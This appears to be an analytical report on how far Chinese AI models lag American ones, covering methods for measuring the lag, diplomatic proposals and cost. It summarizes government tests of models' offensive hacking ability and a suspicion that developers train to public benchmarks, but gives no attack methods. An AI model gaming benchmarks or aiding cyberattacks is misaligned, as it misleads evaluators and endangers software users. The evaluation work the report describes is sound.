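Xi has shown some interest in the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as asking in July for measures "to forestall loss of control". That is well short of an offer to slow down. Hajdari (2026) wrote the same month that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, even as more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies were asking Washington to help set a slower pace.

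Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, dismissed the American belief that China would keep going if America slowed as "complete BS" in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Bessent has stated that belief as a fact. The Center for American Progress suggested that American negotiators find out directly by asking whether China would work on a joint way of pacing development.

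### Agreements that leave the lead alone

Several proposals avoid the problem of the freeze because they don't limit anyone's progress. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two had plenty to discuss. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the US has a security interest in such talks even if it doesn't trust China or share its best models.

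Incident notification is the simplest example. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua University scholars who wrote the 2026 collection, points out that a government may be unable to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an American system broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick and believable explanation would help both countries, whichever had the better models. Xiao and colleagues base their case for cooperation on such dangers, and Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, and the governments agreed to set up a communication channel at the September summit, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

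The Center for American Progress also wanted both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thought the US might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people everywhere download. Unlike most of the proposals, this one works without an agreement. It requires care about what to publish, since some research on control could also make models more capable.

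Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists is harder, although it was the aim Bessent announced in May. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to keeping uranium out of the wrong hands, which the US and the Soviet Union both wanted despite their rivalry. The comparison fits closed models and chips fairly well, but China's best models are mostly open-weight, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A rule to keep powerful models from such groups would therefore mainly restrict Chinese companies, for which open releases are one of the main ways to compete.

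Beijing seems to have anticipated this. In a post that analysts read as China's conditions for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition, and for proof that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress thought the US could largely meet the demand for equal rules. Washington had already delayed or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while its secret licensing arrangement exempted Chinese open-weight models.

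China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the principle of human control in the 2024 nuclear agreement to biological threats that AI makes worse. That would give the US and China a narrow subject on which they already agree in principle. But neither this nor a hotline would give safety researchers more time before the next generation of models. To gain that time, the two governments would have to limit what their companies build, and the terms would again depend on which country was ahead.

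## How test scores are turned into a lag in months

In the published methods, an analyst combines each model's results on many tests into one score, then looks up when American models first reached the score of the best Chinese one. Reasonable choices at either step can change the estimated lag by several months. For example, DeepSeek estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was three to six months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. Two governments that wanted to write the size of the lead into an agreement would need a way of measuring it that both accepted.

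### CAISI's method

A pupil who gets 70 percent on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80 percent on an easy exam. If enough other pupils have taken both exams, an examiner can use their results to work out how much harder the first one was and put everyone on the same scale. Item response theory does this for individual questions, estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI applies it with AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

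In the version CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI starts with the record of which models solved which tasks, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit the record best.

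Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because each task has only one number. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. As a result, models that took the same tests are ranked only by the weighted number of tasks they solved, and solving a hard task counts no more than solving an easy one.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 90 percent chance of success means odds of 9 to 1. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI sets its scale so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

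CAISI scored GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in its May 2026 comparison, at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high on any task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9. V4's odds are then 9 divided by 14, or about 0.64, which is a 39 percent chance. The table adds an easier and a harder task:

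| Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 88% |
| Medium | 90% | 39% |
| Hard | 50% | 7% |
| Average of the three | 80% | 44% |

The averages come close to the two models' actual scores on PortBench, a CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44. A 14-fold difference in odds on every task can look much smaller in the overall score because most tests include some tasks that are easy for both models and some that are hard for both.

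CAISI fitted the model to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. It weighted five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and math), as well as the benchmarks within each domain. Otherwise a benchmark with thousands of questions would have counted far more than one with a few dozen.

CAISI converts test scores into a lag in months by plotting the scores against the models' release dates. It draws one straight line through the American models that set a new national record and another through the Chinese models that did the same. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, and the lines were also roughly eight months apart.

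The same figures imply that the US frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month, if GPT-5 stood near 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 the following April. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals about half a month, which is far too small to explain a disagreement of two to five months.

Changing the tests can matter more. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, which implies that GLM-5.2 was ahead of V4 by about four months of American progress. But the two Chinese models finished within about two percentage points of each other on the seven tests that both took in full.

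GLM-5.2 did better in cybersecurity, scoring 39 percent on one test compared with V4's 32 percent, although CAISI had estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks. But the July tests also left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 in May. Some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six probably came from the change in tests.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI builds its index from scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It assumes that scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as models become more capable, and it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply its scores rise. Benchmarks can share a scale because some models were tested on several of them. Even an old test that every new model passes and a new test that every old model would fail can be linked through models from the years in between. Epoch fixes the units by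 setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI measures the American lead for each day in its data. It takes the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. With data up to December 2025, this method gave an average lead of seven months and a range of four to 14. The 14-month lead ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it.

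When Epoch AI did that analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch's scores of September 1, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passes o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. The table uses the September scores to give the lag of later Chinese models on the day each was released, counted from the release of the first American model that scored at least as high.

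| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | ECI | First American model at least as good | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

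Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored slightly higher on this scale. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it changes the lag by three and a half months. The best American score hardly rose between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so a slightly higher Chinese score near that level can move the matching date from August to November. The lag also depends on whether it is measured for one model or for the whole country. That week, DeepSeek was more than eight months behind, while China as a whole was five months behind.

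K3 was 4.4 months behind on release. No better Chinese model had appeared by September 1, so by then the lag had grown to nearly six months. Epoch's 90 percent range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If we treat the American scores as exact, the lag on release day could have been from about three to seven months.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

A score gap can grow while the lag shrinks. DeepSeek-V2, the Chinese model that matched GPT-4 in May 2024, was only three ECI points behind the best American model but 14 months behind in time. Two years later, V4 Pro was more than 12 points behind but only eight and a half months behind in time. American models had improved slowly in the year after GPT-4, so a small gap in points meant a long lag.

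Epoch AI dates the change of pace to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason. An eight-point gap equals a lag of about seven months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch used its index to compare open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026. They reported a gap of eight points and a lag of four months, but at 14 points a year, eight points should have been nearly seven months.

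Most of the difference comes from what counted as catching up. Epoch AI allowed for error in the scores by rebuilding the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these versions. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of two points, an open model that is three points behind will still score higher about 7 percent of the time, so it counts as having caught up. Three points is more than two and a half months of progress at the current pace.

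Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from four months to six when it required the open model's score to be strictly higher. Dividing the eight-point gap by 14 points a year gives about seven months. The remaining difference of about a month may be because the division assumes smooth progress, whereas Epoch counted the days between actual releases, which move the frontier unevenly.

The 5 percent rule is a fair way to estimate when an open model might have caught up, but the six-month figure is a better estimate of when it probably did and a better comparison with CAISI's estimates for China. An earlier Epoch AI analysis used a similar allowance for error and found that open models lagged by an average of 3.5 months in the years up to October 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Readers could easily mistake such figures for the Chinese lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are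 open-weight, but Epoch put the Chinese lag at twice as long for roughly the same years. Part of that difference is real, because Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, briefly matched the best closed model in 2024.

The rule also changes the lag for V4 Pro, even with the same score on the same scale. Counting from the first American model with at least its score gives 8.5 months. Under Epoch's one-point allowance, GPT-5 counts as a tie, so the count starts in October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro came out with a score 1.05 points above V4 Pro's. That gives 6.5 months. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would also have been a tie, and the lag would have been five months. Epoch's smooth trend line reached V4 Pro's score in July 2025, which gives nine months.

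### Arena points and percentages

Many headlines about the lead use percentages. According to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or "just 2.7%", on Arena. Arena is a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

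Arena scores also work like chess ratings. The higher-rated model's expected share of votes, leaving out ties, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. With a 39-point lead, Opus 4.6 would win 56 of 100 comparisons with Dola-Seed. Chinese models have become much more competitive on this measure since May 2023, when the American lead was more than 300 points and the best American model would have won at least 85 of 100.

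The 2.7 percent, however, has no useful meaning. It is 39 divided by a score of about 1,450, and only differences between Arena scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the expected votes unchanged but reduce the American lead to 1.6 percent, while subtracting 1,000 would raise it to almost 9 percent. Zero is an arbitrary point on Arena's scale, as it is in Celsius, where a day of 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as one of 10.

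The 39 points can't be converted into months on their own, but Arena's text ranking gives a rough lag for Kimi K3. Axios reported that K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the ranking that July. If no American model had ranked higher than Opus 4.8 until Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, K3 was about five weeks behind. Epoch's index puts the same model's lag at 4.4 months. Arena measures which answers people like, and a model can write answers people like before it can do everything its rivals can.

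Percentages of tasks solved are somewhat better, since zero means no tasks solved. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, that the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap was around 3 percent by October.

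Even these figures depend mainly on which tests go into them. On CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 6 percent behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 44 percent behind on PortBench. The gap between the best models will always be small on a test they have almost mastered, since no model can score above 100 percent.

### Why the estimates for DeepSeek V4 disagree

On the reasoning tests behind DeepSeek's estimate, the company wrote in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both were about two months old, and DeepSeek allowed for a somewhat longer lag than that. CAISI agreed that DeepSeek's published results put V4 about level with models two months old. It got a very different answer from its own tests:

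| Test | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Math | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Math | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Math | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
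| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | Held-out | 79% | 63% | Not reported | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

On the math and science tests, V4 was within six percentage points of GPT-5.5, and it beat or nearly matched Opus 4.6. Anyone who looked only at those results would agree with DeepSeek. On the last three tests, V4 was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 and at least 14 behind Opus 4.6.

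The weighting determines how much the last three count. The average gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 is 14 points if each of the nine tests has equal weight. It rises to 20 if each of the five domains has equal weight, as CAISI does it, because abstract reasoning and cybersecurity have one test each and V4 did badly on both. If only math and science count, the gap is about four points. CAISI's statistical model is more complicated than an average, but the weights also push its result toward a larger gap.

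PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, so developers can't have trained on the questions. This suggests that Chinese developers may train their models to score highly on well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimated the gap between open and closed models "almost by a factor of two". The disagreement over V4 is about that size, since eight months is nearly twice the middle of DeepSeek's range. Epoch's researchers also thought that open models did worse on private tests and that their four-month estimate could therefore be too low.

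Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do in order to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their benchmark results to this alone, because their models are strong.

CAISI's scores are another reason for caution about this explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, has almost the same pattern as V4. It came within nine or ten points of GPT-5.5 on every public math, science and software test, but was 37 points behind on PortBench. V4's largest deficit was on a cybersecurity test whose questions are public. Much of the pattern probably comes from the tests themselves. The math and science tests are now too easy to separate a good model from the best one, whether or not the developer trained on them. PortBench and the cybersecurity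 test are hard enough to show the difference, and they require a model to work through a long task using tools.

Results also varied by subject before V4. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 93 percent on the Stanford math questions, against 92 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. CAISI didn't convert those results into a lag in months, and a reader could have judged the two models about equal or far apart depending on the test.

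DeepSeek had its own evidence for a longer lag. On an internal test of agent work, in which models carry out tasks in many steps, V4 did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months earlier, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier. If those two models fairly represent the American frontier in such work, the test implies a lag of five to seven months, which is at the upper end of DeepSeek's published range or just beyond it.

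The same thing happened with Kimi K3 that summer. According to scaling01, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on only 12. Sol was a week old at the time, so a comparison with OpenAI on Moonshot's chosen tests would show no lag. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that the model also came second on an outside ranking, the Vals AI index. But on Epoch's larger set of benchmarks, it scored almost four points below Sol. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities, and its overall score for K3 is based on a single benchmark, so it can't establish the overall lag.

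### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps the questions private. If the test happened to suit American models, for example by using tools that their developers train on, nobody else could find out. CAISI promised a detailed description in May but gave only a short one in its July report. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, advises evaluators with private tests to share a representative subset of tasks, or at least details of the method, so that others can judge whether the results are fair. CAISI has helped somewhat by publishing its token budgets and the agent software it used.

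Keeping PortBench private also keeps it useful, because a public version would soon be in every developer's training data. The semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2 provides a partial check on the PortBench result. An outside organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, made that test, and V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by about as much on it as on PortBench.

Another worry is that CAISI picked tests that would make V4 look bad. CAISI says it committed to the whole set before it saw the results, which rules out choosing tests afterward, but it already had a good idea of where Chinese models were weak. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported that the gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Those subjects were two of the five domains in the V4 evaluation. A government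 has good reason to care about them because they bear on national security, but a hospital choosing a model to summarize records might weight the tests differently.

CAISI could also have run the Chinese model badly. The LessWrong post warns that companies hosting open models sometimes do this without noticing, which would inflate the gap, especially on private tests. CAISI ran V4 on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the math tests; without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. These are good precautions, but matching a GPQA score doesn't prove that the model ran correctly on long programming tasks, and CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

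CAISI's statistical method also has critics. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which statisticians developed the method. CAISI had 35 models, some of them successive versions from the same company, whereas an exam board may have thousands of pupils. The one-parameter formula also assumes that a single ability explains success on every task. V4's results fit that assumption poorly. The model was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in math but far behind it in cybersecurity, so its overall score of 800 doesn't describe its ability in either area very well.

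The political objection is that the US government is evaluating a rival's models. When CAISI published its September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady.

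The two charts may conflict less than they seem to. CAISI's scale measures odds, so a gap that stays the same in percentage points can widen on it. If two models score 50 and 40 percent, the better one's odds of success are 1.5 times the other's. If they later score 90 and 80 percent, the ratio is 2.25, although the gap is still ten points. CAISI's figure of eight months doesn't depend on whether the gap is widening.

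Some of CAISI's later findings were also favorable to China. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported a shorter lag for it than for V4. It also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Epoch's estimate is the best check on CAISI's, because Epoch is independent of the government and can't use PortBench. Both place V4 just below GPT-5.

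## What a lag in months leaves out

Even if every evaluator agreed that Chinese AI was six months behind, that figure would be an average over many skills and would cover only released models. It also would not show how much AI improves in six months or what it costs to use. Counting unreleased models would probably lengthen the American lead, and faster progress makes each month of that lead matter more. China's low prices make the lead matter less for everyday work. Differences between skills can raise or lower the estimate.

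### Some skills lag more than others

According to scaling01, in July 2026 Kimi K3 was level with Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Any overall lag depends on how an index weights such skills. Agent work and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, compared with about five months on the ECI.

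Governments have examined hacking ability most closely. A week after K3 came out, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published the results of joint tests of it. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. The most serious outcome is code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Another test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

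| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in code execution | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The evaluators called these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary customer would get less help from the American models than the table suggests, so the gap between those models and K3 may be smaller for a would-be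 attacker.

The large score gap also didn't mean a long lag. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to do so was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched on April 7 and succeeded in three of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Measured by first completion of the attack, K3 was a little over three months behind, less than its lag on the ECI. But one success in ten is a low bar, and the most capable closed models have since succeeded in six or seven of ten.

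UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, estimated the lag of two other Chinese models by finding American models that did equally well. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and the 32-step attack. The table adds the Chinese models' lags on Epoch's general index for comparison.

| Model | Short cyber tasks | Simulated network attack | General ability (ECI) |
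|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months | 6.9 months |

AISI summarized this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI had found cybersecurity to be one of V4's weakest subjects, but on AISI's short tasks both models were closer to the frontier than they were in general. Task length seems to affect the lag at least as much as the subject does. In *Import AI 465*, Clark took the longer lag on the network attack as a hint that open models can look strong while generalizing less well. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI was more cautious, because it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

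AISI also warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match that spring's big jump in American models' hacking ability. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched it on at least one kind of test. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro, so the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

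*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. On the easiest network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder one, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did, though their average progress was similar. Neither completed the hardest in 12 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run.

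With so few attempts, AISI could have missed moderate differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. It also didn't test writing exploits, where K3 had been so weak in July. The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak there because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a Chinese company copying Claude's answers would collect few on that subject. If that is right, K3.1 Pro may still be further behind at writing exploits than at attacking networks.

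### Models that companies have not released

Almost every published lag runs from one release date to another. Companies have working models before the public does, so the lag between the models that actually exist is

published lag + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time between a company having a model and releasing it. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. Suppose the American model that K3 matched had also waited six weeks. K3's lag of 4.4 months on the ECI would become about 5.8 months if Moonshot had released it at once, or 4.8 months if Moonshot had held it for a month.

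Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that in April it released the model only to selected organizations and began an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI. The public first got a similar model when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 15 weeks after its own staff got Mythos Preview.

This had no effect on K3's measured lag, as scaling01 pointed out, because K3 wasn't nearly as good as Mythos Preview, but it made the score gap larger than a comparison of public models would show. The choice of date affects the lag once a Chinese model reaches Mythos Preview's level, as K3.1 Pro may have done in October for network attacks. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on AISI's new networks, which nobody has shown, K3.1 Pro came six and a half months after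 Mythos Preview's launch and eight months after its first use inside Anthropic.

A model that one company withholds can also lose its lead quickly. Within about a month of Mythos Preview's launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. An estimate that excluded Mythos Preview because of its restricted release would have understated the American frontier in this skill by only a few weeks.

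Outsiders know little about how far ahead the private models are now. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, got unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A reader of the published chart noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) that two unnamed Anthropic models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's pace. This estimate assumes that models with the same date are versions of one another, and it can't cover models missing from the chart.

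In July, scaling01 suspected a much larger reserve of unreleased models. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding back their best models because the legal position was uncertain. GPT-6's release later that year shows that OpenAI had a stronger model on the way, but not that it was ready in July.

Even less is known about unreleased Chinese models, and no outside group seems to have assessed a Chinese developer as METR assessed Anthropic. Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If that is true, Moonshot may have had a model that was better at hacking than the one AISI tested. But the curbs can't have been very strict, since the released model refused none of AISI's tasks.

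American companies probably wait longer than Chinese ones, in general, to release their models. They test more thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 thought could add another month to the lead, and the US government has delayed or restricted some of their releases. Adding a few weeks to a couple of months to the estimated US lead therefore seems reasonable, but it would be wrong if a Chinese company were withholding its best model.

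### Six months at different speeds

AI now improves faster than it did when most people first learned to think of the lead in months. METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it and recording how long they take, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model may need far less time.

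In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Its January 2026 update (METR 2026) put the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months by November.

If a follower is L months behind and the horizon doubles every D months, the leader's models can manage tasks 2^(L/D) times as long:

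| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
| 6 months | 1.8 times as long | 3.2 times as long |
| 9 months | 2.4 times as long | 5.7 times as long |

At the faster pace, China could cut its lag from six months to three and still be just as far behind in the length of task its models can handle.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, including tasks that some of them failed. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. A change of 10 percent either way in METR's latest figure would put the factor for a six-month lag between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and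 a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Much of that error would cancel out when comparing two models, so the ratio between their horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone.

Equal ratios don't always mean equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past the easy range, which if anything makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because the older seven-month trend included that range.

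A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, six months of progress lengthens the time horizon on everyday research tasks by less than a factor of 3.2.

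Other measures, including Epoch AI's index, still suggest that AI progress has sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR looked only at Anthropic and estimated that progress had recently been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought most of this speedup probably came from AI's help with research. That would favor whichever company has the best models for research, even if nobody outside the company can use them.

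The faster pace matters most to people who see the lead as a military or economic advantage. For defenders trying to repair software before attackers get better tools, calendar months are still the right unit. AISI describes the lag as defenders' preparation time, because they can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders had about as long to prepare for K3.1 Pro as for GLM-5.2, but K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking.

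### Price and use

A lag compares what models can do, whatever they cost. In its July tests, AISI also recorded the cost per task, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| American model | Cost per task | Chinese model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 was about two and a half times cheaper and V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the Chinese models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may differ. The comparison also leaves out every task that only one model could solve reliably, and a better model is most likely to be worth its higher price on those tasks.

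Some people think prices like these matter more to a country than having the best model. A country benefits from AI when its companies, hospitals and government offices use it, and they will use it for more things if it is cheap. Microsoft's Brad Smith and the former Chinese central banker Zhu Min have argued along these lines. On this view, a country that uses slightly older models in every factory could gain more than one that uses the newest models in a few laboratories.

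A cheap model can also make up for some of its weakness by trying again. In a forum post, louismegatron compared DeepSeek and Moonshot models from 2025 with the best American models of the time, using METR's data. For most pairs, two attempts by the Chinese model were enough to match one by the American model.

That calculation treats the two attempts as independent, so that a model with a 50 percent chance would succeed at least once 75 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent. Of the METR tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a Chinese model behaves the same way and succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50 percent to only about 58 percent. Even that gain requires someone to recognize which of the two answers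 is right.

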